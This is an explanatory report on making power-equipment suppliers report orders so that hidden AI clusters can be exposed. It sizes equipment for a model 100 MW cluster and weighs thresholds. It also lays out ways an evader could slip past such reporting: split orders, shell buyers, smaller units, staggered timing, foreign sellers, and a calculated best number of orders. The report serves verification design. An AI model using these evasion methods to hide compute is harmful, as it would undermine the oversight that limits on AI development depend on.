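# Evading supplier reporting of power equipment for AI clusters: split orders, second-hand units and utility spares

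## What would suppliers report, and how much equipment does an AI cluster need?

Supplier reporting is a proposed duty on companies that sell heavy electrical equipment, such as transformers, turbines and switchgear, to tell an authority about certain orders and the buyers behind them. It would be meant to expose undeclared AI clusters. An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips that work together, usually in one data center, to train or run AI models. Any future limit on such clusters, whether in a treaty or in domestic law, would need a way to check for hidden ones. Most research on the problem concerns the chips. Power equipment is also worth watching because a hundred thousand chips draw as much electricity as a fair-sized town, and the machines that deliver it are heavy, expensive and often slow to obtain.

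A supplier reporting duty needs a threshold, meaning a size, value or quantity above which the seller must report an order. Otherwise sellers would have to report even a transformer for a supermarket. A company or state that wants to keep its cluster unreported (the evader) might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its order, buying used equipment or using spares held by utilities. How well these methods work depends on how much equipment a cluster needs, in what sizes, and on exactly what the rule counts.

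### Where the idea comes from

The literature on supplier reporting is thin. The closest to a founding text is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It describes six main layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power draw, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Information from suppliers appears only in a two-sentence entry among 15 supplementary mechanisms. According to the entry, suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers, since data centers contain many specialised components besides chips. The entry does not mention transformers, set a threshold or put a duty on anyone.

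Baker and colleagues put a mechanism on that lower list if it is too narrow to complete any part of verification, or if it is "clearly circumventable even if implemented well". They add that evading a weak mechanism can trigger a stronger one. In their example, a builder who puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites must hire one of the few firms with experience of such work, where somebody may talk. The same reasoning applies to transformers. An evader who avoids the manufacturer has to deal with brokers, repair shops or utility staff, so a threshold that can be evaded may still be useful because it pushes the purchase toward people who notice it.

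*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two further methods. With customs data, an authority would compare a region's imports with what its declared data centers could plausibly need, and treat an unexplained surge as a sign of cheating. With financial intelligence, banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspected money laundering. The customs example concerns high-performance chips "or other critical components", and the paper does not explicitly extend it to transformers.

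Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade each method. They name shell corporations as a way to evade financial intelligence, and these would also work against a report on power equipment. A shell corporation has little business of its own and would buy the equipment for a hidden owner. It would appear in the report as an ordinary customer unless the seller also had to name the beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls the buyer.

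By 2026 a more ambitious version of the idea, modelled on anti-money-laundering systems, was in circulation. It would join company registers, customs records, building permits, grid-connection requests, job advertisements and satellite images into one network, then search it for new shell companies and for orders split between firms. The proposal is still a rough sketch, but it could add context that equipment reports lack on their own. For example, an invoice for three transformers is more significant if the buyer is a six-month-old company that has just leased an industrial plot.

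None of these proposals includes a draft reporting form. A useful report would have to identify the seller, the buyer and the buyer's beneficial owner, and give the type, rating, voltage and serial number of each machine, the price, the delivery address and the date. Sellers already have most of this information, but they often cannot confirm who really owns the buyer or where the machine will end up, which are the details an investigator would want most.

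No rule requiring suppliers to report power equipment for AI clusters appears to be in force anywhere as of December 2026. The closest American proposals would apply to data center operators. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October 2026, would require operators to disclose who owns a facility and how much energy and water it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, 2026). Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have a bill under which any AI data center larger than 50 megawatts would have to file a yearly report on its environmental impact with the Environmental Protection Agency (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The federal energy regulator,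 FERC, has also told NERC, which writes grid reliability rules, to prepare standards for data centers and other computing loads (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026).

All of these measures work only on sites that somebody admits exist. An evader files nothing, and a daily fine hurts them only after the site is discovered. The main argument for supplier reporting is that it would put the duty to report on a party with no stake in keeping the site secret.

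### How power reaches the chips

A site that buys its electricity from the grid receives it over a transmission line, commonly at 69 to 230 kilovolts (kV), because a high voltage lets a modest conductor carry a lot of power. The power first passes through high-voltage switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect, protect and isolate a circuit. It then enters the main transformers, which lower the voltage to about 13.8 or 34.5 kV. These stand outdoors in a fenced substation, and the larger ones weigh many tens of tonnes. Medium-voltage switchgear then sends the power to the buildings along several cables, called feeders.

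Smaller distribution transformers beside each data hall, often rated at around 2.5 megavolt-amperes each, lower the voltage again to the 400 to 480 volts that data center equipment typically takes. Low-voltage switchboards divide the supply among the rows of servers. Uninterruptible power supplies, which combine batteries and electronics, protect some or all of this supply against short outages. Power supplies in the racks then convert alternating current into the direct current that chips use. The cooling plant draws on the same transformers.

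A site with its own gas turbines may not need a transmission connection or main transformers, because the turbines' generators produce medium-voltage power that can go straight to the medium-voltage switchgear. A builder in a hurry would probably choose aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines and are smaller and quicker to install than large power-station turbines. On-site generation therefore replaces one conspicuous purchase, the main transformers, with another, the turbines. Everything downstream of the medium-voltage switchgear stays the same, which matters a good deal for the choice of threshold.

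### A model cluster of 100 MW

Engineers size this equipment in two units. A megawatt (MW) measures the power that a site uses or generates. A megavolt-ampere (MVA) measures what a transformer can carry, and for the same load the figure is slightly larger, because motors and power supplies draw some current that does no useful work but still heats the transformer's windings. The ratio between the two is the power factor:

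MVA = MW ÷ power factor

The example cluster is a hidden site that draws 100 MW, including cooling. At a power factor of 0.95, a reasonable assumption for a modern data center, it needs 100 ÷ 0.95, or about 105 MVA of transformer capacity. Two 60 MVA main transformers would carry that load, and a careful builder would add a third so that the site could keep running if one failed. Closer to the servers, the site would need about 42 distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA (105 ÷ 2.5), each with its own low-voltage switchboard. These counts are illustrative, and a real design would differ in detail.

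The same method gives the figures for sites a tenth of the size and ten times the size. The last column converts power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kilowatt for each.

| Site load | Transformer capacity needed | Main transformers, for example | 2.5 MVA units, before redundancy | H100-equivalents |
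|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10.5 MVA | one of 12 MVA, plus one in reserve | about 4 | about 10,000 |
| 100 MW (model cluster) | 105 MVA | two of 60 MVA, plus one in reserve | about 42 | about 100,000 |
| 1,000 MW | 1,053 MVA | four of 300 MVA, plus one in reserve; or eighteen of 60 MVA, plus reserves | about 421 | about 1 million |

Redundancy could raise the number of small units well above the minimum of 42. The model cluster needs about 84 if every hall has two full supply paths, or about 56 if four units share the load of three. Commercial operators pay for this redundancy because their customers will not tolerate outages. An evader might not, because a training run saves its progress at intervals and can restart after a failure. A builder who cares more about secrecy than uptime could stay close to 42 small units and perhaps do without the third main transformer too. Equipment counts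 from ordinary data centers will therefore tend to overstate how much equipment a hidden one needs.

Relatively few kinds of customer have a use for a 60 MVA transformer, which is utility or heavy-industrial equipment. A regulator would therefore learn more from a reported sale of one than from a sale of a 2.5 MVA unit, which a factory, a hospital or a shopping center might order. But an evader can avoid buying the 60 MVA unit by generating power on site, building several smaller sites, or using a larger number of medium-sized transformers. The 2.5 MVA units are much harder to avoid, since nearly every design has to bring the power down to low voltage somewhere.

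If the evader generates its own power, the equipment to monitor would be turbines instead of the 60 MVA units. The model cluster would need two to four aeroderivative turbines of 30 to 50 MW each, plus one in reserve.

### Five kinds of threshold

The simplest rule would cover every transformer or generator above a given **unit rating**. A 50 MVA threshold would catch all three of the model cluster's main transformers, assuming the builder buys them at 60 MVA. The builder could avoid reporting by using four 30 MVA units instead, or five with a reserve. If the threshold were 20 MVA, eleven 10 MVA units would still go unreported, but they would need more land, switchgear and installation work. A rating rule therefore makes evasion more expensive but never fully prevents it. No threshold a regulator could accept would be low enough to catch the 2.5 MVA units individually.

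**Voltage.** An existing rule sets a voltage threshold, but for a different purpose. President Trump signed Executive Order 14421, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), on August 26, 2026. It addresses the risk that an adversary could use foreign-made grid equipment for sabotage or cut off its supply. The order bans the purchase, import, transfer or installation of such equipment where the Energy Secretary finds both a link to a covered foreign entity and an undue risk. It mentions AI and data centers only in the preamble, among the reasons the country depends more on electricity than it did, and it does not require sellers to report their orders.

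It is useful here because it specifies which equipment it covers. Its definition of the bulk-power system includes transmission lines of 69 kV or more and excludes local distribution facilities. Its equipment list includes substation transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, generation turbines, backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies. It sets no minimum size for any of them, but the item must serve the bulk-power system's substations, control rooms or generating stations.

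A seller can read a voltage off a nameplate, and that is a real attraction. To see which AI sites a 69 kV line would catch, it helps to work out the current, which for a three-phase supply is

amperes = (MVA × 1,000) ÷ (1.73 × kV)

At 138 kV the model cluster draws about 440 amperes. At 13.8 kV it would draw 4,400, far more than one ordinary distribution feeder can carry, so a grid-connected 100 MW site will nearly always take a transmission connection and exceed the 69 kV threshold. A 10 MW site at 13.8 kV draws the same 440 amperes, which a single feeder can carry. Ten such sites would match the model cluster's power without any transformer above 69 kV, and a site that runs on its own turbines could stay below the threshold at any size. A voltage threshold is therefore good at finding large grid-connected sites, which utilities already know about.

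Other parts of the order would be worth copying. The ban on "transfer" covers resale as well as new equipment. A separate clause forbids any transaction meant to evade the order, which would cover a purchase split to escape it. The order also calls for the Energy Secretary to recommend ways to inventory the risky equipment already on the grid, and even a partial inventory like that would help a regulator trying to follow used transformers.

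It is unclear how much of this will take effect. The department has until December 24 to publish rules. It requested comments until October 9, and *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, described the most consequential questions as how to treat installed equipment and what "foreign-produced" means. In late October, POWER Magazine's *Executive Order 14421* (2026) still presented the order's reach as dependent on how the department chose to apply it.

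A reporting threshold based on order value is easy to audit, because every sale has an invoice, but it fits this equipment badly. A turbine generator costs many times as much as a distribution transformer, so a single figure would either miss the transformers or cover many kinds of minor generating plant. If prices rise, a fixed threshold may also cover twice as many orders a few years later. Where used transformers sell for less than new ones of the same capacity, buyers could order more used capacity without being reported, and used sales are the least well documented.

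A rule based on **cumulative purchases per buyer** adds up what one customer has bought over a period, say twelve months. It is the first of the five rules that could catch purchases of the small transformers. With a limit of 50 MVA a year, one buyer could take 20 of the 2.5 MVA units before the next one triggered a report. Buying the model cluster's 42 units without triggering a report would therefore take three buyers, or one buyer and more than two years. Each manufacturer knows only its own sales, so the authority would have to collect records of small orders from all of them. It would also need an aggregation rule, which adds related orders together before comparing them with the threshold, to treat three shell buyers with one beneficial owner as a single customer.

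Suppliers could report **cumulative capacity per site**, which comes closest to showing a verifier whether one place has received enough equipment for a large cluster. The Barragán and Beyer bill sets a threshold of this type at 50 MW, half the size of the model cluster. But the bill applies to operators, who know what they have built. A transformer maker knows a delivery address, which may be a contractor's yard, and has no reason to be told if the transformer is later moved. For suppliers to report by site, buyers would have to declare the final location, and someone would have to visit a sample of the declared sites to check.

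As a reporting rule moves from unit rating toward site capacity, it gets closer to the actual target but requires information that sellers are less able to supply. A workable scheme would probably combine a unit-rating threshold for large machines with a cumulative threshold for small ones.

### Which sizes matter

A reporting rule adds little if it finds only clusters that other methods would find anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten give the most direct estimate of what those methods can do. They ask at what size each method of finding hidden computing capacity stops working, and consider four sizes: 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, or roughly 100 MW, 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW.

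They judge that, without deliberate concealment, sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents and above are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those at or below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site can use the air-cooled chillers also found on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. A satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size.

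Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively concealing them, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They acknowledge that much of the evidence is thin. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites than outsiders know. They also note that a site of any size can escape electricity monitoring by generating its own power. This supports the case for supplier reporting, since the builder would still have to get generators from someone.

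Comparing these limits with the equipment counts suggests where supplier reports could add something. A 1,000 MW cluster needs hundreds of distribution transformers and much other equipment, but satellites and utilities have a good chance of finding it without supplier reports. A 1 MW cluster needs one small transformer, and no reporting rule could pick out that order. Between about 10 MW and somewhat above 100 MW, a concealed site may escape detection by satellite but still has to buy a noticeable amount of equipment. The case for reporting is strongest toward the upper end of this range, where the model cluster sits. It is already weak at 10 MW, where a cluster needs only one modest main transformer and four or five small ones.

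Distributed training is a serious objection to drawing the band so neatly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that it could let many groups of, for example, 5,000 chips combine in one large run. At 1 kilowatt per chip, each group would draw about 5 MW and need two or three distribution transformers. Twenty groups would equal the model cluster, but each would be below the size at which satellites work well. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier should mainly track chips and the chip supply chain rather than search for secret data centers. That seems right as a first priority, because chips are closer than power equipment to what an agreement would regulate, and far fewer companies make them.

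Tracking power equipment is still useful as a second check on chips that are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips pose no threat unless they are running, and running all of them would take about 1,000 MW.

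AI Futures Project's *Plan A* accompanies AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese diversion effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The forecasters say they remain quite uncertain about covert projects. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a blog summary by Astral Codex Ten, they expect to locate about 98.5% of existing chips, partly through chip companies' customer records. The forecast already relies on supplier records, but for chips rather than power equipment.

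The scenario supposes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the small percentages in the interval amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them. At 1 kilowatt each, the low end would need 200 MW, as much as two model clusters, and the high end as much as 28. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would reduce the power demand, perhaps by a lot, but the hidden project in this forecast would still need dozens of transformers at least.

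### A private evader and a state

That forecast concerns a government, and most of the verification literature also assumes the evader is a state. Baker and colleagues test their mechanisms against states determined to conceal a violation, and Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat. Supplier reporting looks very different when the evader is a private company.

The reporting duty constrains a private evader in a country that enforces it. A seller who doesn't report gains little beyond the one sale and risks a penalty. The evader cannot order the manufacturer to falsify a report, cannot see what other sellers have filed, and has to pay through banks that also have reporting duties. It is left with commercial options: using more buyers, ordering smaller units, buying on the secondary market (from owners, brokers and repair shops instead of the maker), or finding an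 owner willing to part with existing equipment.

A state that controls its own suppliers can tell them what to report. It can exempt an order on security grounds, record the transformers as part of a real grid expansion, or take them from a state utility without a sale. No reporting threshold, however low, prevents this, because the reports go first to the government hiding the cluster. China is the obvious example. Much of the foreign-made equipment on which the American grid depends comes from there, according to POWER Magazine, and a country that exports grid equipment on that scale has little need to import transformers for a secret site. Foreign inspectors could ask for factory records, but they would need an independent way to check whether the records were complete.

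Many states fall in between. If a government has to import its large transformers or turbines, foreign sellers' reports, combined with the kind of customs data that Wasil and colleagues describe, could show that more equipment is entering the country than its declared projects need. Exporters' reports could also help when a company builds in a friendly country with the quiet approval of its officials, since those reports may be sound even if local ones are worthless. A reporting rule would therefore need to cover exports as well as domestic sales, and its value against a given state would depend on how much of the equipment chain that state can make itself.

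## How far can an order be split across sellers, buyers and time?

A private evader who has to buy from sellers with a reporting duty can try to split the order so that each purchase is too small to report. The evader can use several sellers, buy through several shell companies, space the orders out over months or years, or choose smaller machines. Each method works against some thresholds but not others, so the choice of what to count matters at least as much as the size of the threshold. No reporting rule for power equipment appears to be in force, so the evidence comes from arithmetic on the model cluster and from current equipment markets.

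### Four ways to split

Buying from several makers doesn't help an evader avoid a threshold on unit rating. If the threshold is 50 MVA, any seller of a 60 MVA transformer has to report it. Using several makers works better against a limit on order value or cumulative capacity, as long as each seller counts only its own sales. With a limit of 50 MVA a year, the evader could buy 14 of the 2.5 MVA distribution transformers from each of three makers. Each maker would count 35 MVA and report nothing. If all three had to report their small orders to the authority, it could add them up and find 105 MVA under one name.

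Shell buyers hide the size of the order from the clerk by listing the same 42 transformers under three names, unless an aggregation rule and good ownership records allow the purchases to be counted together. If the reporting threshold is based on unit rating, the supplier still has to report a sale to a shell buyer, but the authority must find out why an unfamiliar company has bought a 60 MVA transformer.

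Shell companies are also at a disadvantage when competing for orders. *Transformer troubles*, by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, describes buyers competing for production slots. A manufacturer with a full order book has little reason to give a slot to a company with no history, at least without a large deposit.

Spacing orders out helps mainly against thresholds that count over a period, and how much it helps depends on whether that period is fixed or rolling. If a 50 MVA annual limit resets every January, one buyer can order 20 units on December 31 and 20 more the next day. With a rolling window, which looks back twelve months from each order, the buyer would have to wait a year to order the second 20 and another year to order the last two. Distribution transformers took 30 weeks to arrive on average in the second quarter of 2025, according to EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain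 Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. At that pace, the fortieth transformer would arrive after about 19 months and the forty-second after about 31. The evader might skip the last two, since 40 units can carry 95 MW.

A rule also has to specify whether the order date or the delivery date counts. In March 2026 the South Korean turbine maker Doosan Enerbility signed a single contract for seven 380 MW turbines, for delivery to an American data center, one a month from May 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Gas Turbine Export to US*. Under a rule based on order dates, an authority would learn of all seven more than three years before the first one shipped. Under one based on delivery dates, it would get one report a month starting in 2029, when the site would be nearly ready for them.

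Choosing smaller machines, such as four 30 MVA or eleven 10 MVA main transformers for the model cluster, is the only form of splitting that avoids a report under a unit-rating threshold. It doesn't help evade a cumulative limit, because the total capacity stays the same. It also does little to evade a voltage threshold unless the evader has a lower-voltage supply or its own generators.

Generators also come in small sizes, and legitimate data centers already buy them. The engine maker INNIO is supplying 300 gas engines totalling 1.5 GW, or about 5 MW each, for American data centers (Mishra, 2026, *INNIO wins 1.5GW power equipment order from VoltaGrid*). A 790 MW off-grid plant in Texas will run on 42 engines of about 19 MW each (Reed, 2026, *Wartsila Gets New 790 MW Data Centre Power Order in Texas*). The model cluster could run on 20 of the smaller engines or six of the larger ones, not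 counting reserves. A threshold of 25 MW per generator would miss both designs, and neither order would look unusual to a seller.

Set against the five kinds of threshold, the four forms come out as follows.

| | Unit rating (50 MVA) | Voltage (69 kV) | Order value | Capacity per buyer (50 MVA a year) | Capacity per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sellers | No effect | No effect | Works | Works unless the authority pools sellers' records | Works unless the authority pools sellers' records |
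| Shell buyers | Report goes in, under a shell's name | Report goes in, under a shell's name | Works | Works unless the authority knows the beneficial owner | Fails if the delivery address is true |
| Spacing over time | No effect | No effect | Works | Works, slowly | Works only if the count resets |
| Smaller units | Works | Works only with a supply below 69 kV | Helps only if one machine exceeds the limit | No effect | No effect |

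Order value is the weakest column by some distance, and site capacity is the strongest, provided the delivery address is true.

A rule that limits both unit size and annual purchases forces the evader to get around both limits. Suppose it requires a report for any transformer above 50 MVA and for any buyer who takes more than 50 MVA in a year, counting transformers of all sizes. The model cluster's four 30 MVA transformers and 42 small ones total 225 MVA. To buy that much within a year without triggering a report, the evader would have to keep each unit to 50 MVA or less and use at least five shell buyers. Five companies is not many, but each needs a bank account, a plausible reason to buy transformers and somewhere to put them.

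### Few makers, and machines built to order

Large turbines come from very few factories. Buyers in the United States ordered 29 gas turbines of 215 MW or more in the first half of 2026: 13 from GE, eight from Mitsubishi, seven from Doosan and one from Siemens. The figures are from the market tracker McCoy, as reported in ServerNews' *Южнокорейская Doosan Enerbility обошла Siemens Energy по количеству заказов газовых турбин* (2026). A reporting duty on these four companies would be cheap to run, and an evader who split an order among them would still be buying only from companies that had to report.

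The model cluster needs only 100 MW, though, less than half the output of one 215 MW turbine. More companies make turbines of 30 to 50 MW, and an order for one or two of them is a very small part of the market. According to *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026), worldwide turbine orders passed 100 GW in 2025. The model cluster's order would be about a thousandth of that.

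Splitting an order for large transformers is difficult because makers rarely build the same one twice. Pereira (2026) puts the average at about 1.3 transformers per design in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a set of slides for the grid operator PJM. An evader who orders from three makers therefore pays for three designs and gives three engineering teams the voltages and cooling requirements of the same site. Transformers that share a load in parallel need closely matched voltage ratios and impedances (a measure of how much each one resists the current), so their specifications would tend to be similar. An authority that collected specifications as well as ratings could search for such matches, though it is hard to know without data whether many would be false.

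Small transformers are much harder to single out than large ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* cites government figures of 34 makers in the American market and 1.5 million units shipped in 2021. Most of those units were far smaller than 2.5 MVA, but the 42 in the model cluster would still be hard to find among them. Small transformers are not fully standardized, and an official quoted in the Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* counted almost 40,000 configurations nationwide. But a hidden data hall can use the same configuration as an ordinary one, and an evader has good reason to do so.

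Sellers of heavy equipment also learn where it is going. They have to arrange transport, and they or a contractor usually assemble the equipment on site, fill it with oil if it is a transformer, test it and sign off the warranty. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes Attention on Data Centers* reports that when Baker Hughes sold ten turbines to the power company Twenty20 Energy, the first deliveries were already assigned to data center projects in Georgia and Texas. An evader can have equipment delivered to a yard and move it later, but would then have to find a crew able to move and commission it, and would probably lose some of the maker's warranty.

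Knowing where equipment will be installed may not reveal who will use the power. Twenty20 is a power company, and so is VoltaGrid, which bought INNIO's 300 engines for data centers across the country. Even in an ordinary sale, the buyer named on the invoice may never own a chip. A shell buyer would therefore look less strange posing as a power developer than as a factory, and a rule that required sellers to report only their customer's name would often identify only a developer.

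Evasion can be harder when a machine's parts come from different suppliers. Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that has started making 42 MW aeroderivative turbines, buys the generators for them from Baker Hughes, which has announced an order for 25 generators (Baker Hughes, 2026). If a reporting rule covered generators as well as turbines, regulators would have two chances to record each set.

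Using smaller transformers also requires more switchgear. If every main transformer has a breaker on each side, two 60 MVA units need four breakers and eleven 10 MVA units need 22. The smaller units also need more foundations, more space between them in case of fire, more cable and more protection settings. Switchgear took an average of 44 weeks to arrive in mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). If a rule also counted high-voltage breakers, an evader who bought smaller transformers to avoid one threshold could cross another.

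The effect on lead time is less clear. EEPower gives an average of 128 weeks for power transformers in the same quarter and 30 weeks for distribution transformers, so a design without main transformers could be ready far sooner. But Wood Mackenzie classifies lead times by transformer type, not size, so we can't tell from its averages whether a 30 MVA unit arrives sooner than a 60 MVA unit. The shortage also appears to have eased a little since then.

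### More sellers to choose from

The field of turbine makers is widening. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi hold roughly 80% of the world market, according to Caixin's *China’s Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), but their delivery dates have slipped to 2029 and 2030, and customers who can't wait that long are turning to other manufacturers.

One beneficiary, Italy's Ansaldo Energia, has returned to the American market after more than 30 years with a contract for eight turbines for a Texas data center, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ansaldo returns to the US market with a contract for eight turbines*. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, attributes the return to the surge in demand. Doosan sold its first large turbine less than ten years ago. ServerNews reports that it is now developing 100 MW-class machines, one of which would match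 the model cluster.

Chinese makers matter more for reporting because they may be outside the reach of the authority that wants the reports. On August 28, 2026, a 50 MW turbine left Dongfang Turbine's factory in Sichuan for Kazakhstan, the first Chinese-developed machine of its class to be exported, according to China Daily's *Heavy-duty gas turbine exported* (2026). Two turbines of this size would power the model cluster.

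Another Chinese company, Jereh, already sells to North American technology firms. Its subsidiaries signed seven contracts for gas turbine generators with data center or AI companies between November 2025 and July 2026, according to Tang's *China's Jereh Gains by Limit on USD1.5 Billion Turbine Generator Order*. If a foreign maker has no duty to report, the importer or customs must report instead, and an importer controlled by the evader would be an unreliable source.

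American policy, by contrast, may shrink the supply of transformers. Chinese makers have about 60% of the world's transformer capacity, by Caixin's figures. American utilities had mostly avoided them, but data centers had not, particularly for units of 100 MVA and above, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* (2026). The August order on foreign grid equipment could close off some of that supply, though Wood Mackenzie considers it unclear how the order applies to data centers. The administration is considering a similar ban on Chinese equipment inside data centers, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*. A ban would leave an evader in the United States with fewer legal sellers. It would also encourage some buyers to hide where their equipment came from for reasons unrelated to AI limits, which would give investigators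 more false leads.

New sellers can also expose the evader, because companies entering a market like to advertise their sales. Ansaldo announced its Texas contract, and a news agency photographed the Dongfang turbine on its truck. A customer can ask the seller to keep quiet, as Jereh's did, but a new maker that agrees loses some of the value of one of its first big sales.

New entrants also complicate any threshold tied to the seller's size. South Korean disclosure rules set a threshold of this kind. Doosan had to announce a sale of three turbines in December 2025 because it exceeded 2.5% of the company's revenue of 16.2 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Order for Three Gas Turbines*. The threshold was therefore about 406 billion won, or roughly $300 million. For Jereh, whose revenue is much smaller, it would be about $60 million, since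 Tang reports that a $1.5 billion order equalled about 61% of Jereh's revenue. Under such a rule, a company of Jereh's size would have to disclose a $100 million sale, while Doosan would not. This suits shareholders, who care how much a sale matters to the company, but a verifier would want the same monetary threshold for every seller.

### The odds of being noticed

Orders below the threshold can still attract attention. A bank may query a payment, a haulier may wonder about an address, or a salesperson may mention an odd customer to the authorities. Suppose each order has a probability q that somebody notices it in this way, and that the orders are independent. The chance that one order passes unnoticed is 1 − q, and the chance that all n orders do is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. So

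chance of at least one notice = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each order independently has a 2% chance (q) of being noticed, the chance that at least one is noticed is 18% for 10 orders and 64% for 50. The 2% is only an illustration, as there is no data on how often anyone notices such purchases. But an evader can't simply keep dividing an order into smaller pieces, because each piece adds another invoice and another set of people who might notice.

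Splitting also lowers q, which is why an evader would do it. An order for one distribution transformer is unlikely to attract attention. If q fell exactly in proportion to the size of each order, the evader would gain a little from the first few splits and almost nothing after that. For example, if one big order had a 50% chance of being noticed, the chance of at least one order being noticed would be 40% with ten orders at 5% each and 39% with fifty at 1% each.

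In practice q probably has a floor, because even a small purchase involves a payment, a delivery and somebody to receive it. A simple way to model this is to give each order a fixed 1% risk, plus an equal share of a 50% risk that depends on size:

| Number of orders | q for each order | Chance of at least one notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 44% |
| 10 | 6% | 46% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |

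With these made-up numbers, the best choice is about four orders, and fifty is worse than not splitting at all. Different numbers would move the minimum, but there will be one as long as q has a floor.

A seller who complies will report any order above the threshold, so an evader gains a lot by staying below it. Splitting the orders further mostly adds risk. A sensible evader would therefore place as few orders as the limit allows. For the model cluster under a 50 MVA limit per order, this could mean four orders for the 30 MVA transformers and three for the 42 small ones. If each of these seven orders has a 2% chance of prompting a notice, the chance of at least one notice is 13%, which most evaders with a strong motive would accept.

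The formula's weakest assumption is that each order is detected independently of the others. All the orders for one cluster end up at one site, and perhaps go through one engineer and one haulier. A neighbour who gets curious about the site may expose every order at once, and splitting does not reduce that risk. If the site has a 10% chance of being noticed independently of the orders, the total chance of detection for ten orders at 2% each rises from 18% to 26%.

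Shared details can also make the orders succeed or fail together. If the same plausible story satisfies every seller, the chance that at least one of ten notices something is closer to 2% than to 18%. But the first detection is much more damaging, because an investigator who doubts one order can look up the address and find the others. An evader can weaken these links by using separate addresses, hauliers and engineers, but then more people know something and the equipment is harder to bring together.

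A notice also does not by itself identify the real owner. If an investigator traces one notice in four to the real owner, the effective q falls from 2% to 0.5%. The chance of being identified is then about 5% for 10 orders and 22% for 50.

Sellers can link a repeat customer's orders even when outsiders can't identify the customer. Jereh disclosed that one cloud services provider had now ordered $1.72 billion of generators from it, but withheld the customer's name and the location. Doosan disclosed that the American technology company behind its December sale had also ordered two turbines in October. Outsiders learned from these announcements that someone was building something very large, but not who or where. A reporting rule would need to get the name and site from the seller in confidence, and even then the seller might have only a shell buyer's name.

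### Adding up xAI's transformers

Reporters have already used shipping records to piece together xAI's transformer purchases for its Colossus data center in Tennessee. The original account, *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, draws on American customs data from the trade-records service Datamyne. It identifies at least eight shipments of transformers from China since October 2024, totaling 1,069 packages and 2,218 tonnes. Oligarch Watch (2025) published it on November 25, about thirteen months after the start of the period it covers.

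The recipient in the records was CTC Property LLC, an affiliate that manages the data center for xAI. Once the reporters knew this, they only had to add up what it had received. The link to xAI was easy to find because xAI had no reporting duty to avoid and the site was famous. A hidden cluster would have neither a famous site nor a known affiliate.

The totals are less precise than they look because one transformer can ship as several packages. *Database of Chinese-Manufactured Transformers and Equipment in the U.S. Energy Sector*, compiled from older import records by the grid security campaigner Michael Mabee, includes one consignment of 28 packages weighing 180 tonnes and others that list the transformer's body, radiators and bushings separately. So 1,069 packages could mean a few hundred transformers, or fewer.

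Weight is a better but still rough guide to capacity. Mabee's list includes a 167 MVA transformer for a Texas solar project at 128 tonnes, or about 0.8 tonnes per MVA, and a consignment described as a 2.5 MVA transformer at 13.8 tonnes, or 5.5 tonnes per MVA. At those ratios, xAI's 2,218 tonnes would represent between about 400 and 2,900 MVA. The customs categories narrow this range only slightly. Oligarch Watch found units above 10 MVA and units between 0.65 and 10 MVA, and the second category covers everything from a modest factory's transformer to one that could feed a small data center. Even so, the low estimate is more than the 285 MVA that the model cluster would need for all its transformers, including a main unit in reserve, so anyone who could add up the shipments would know that the site was large.

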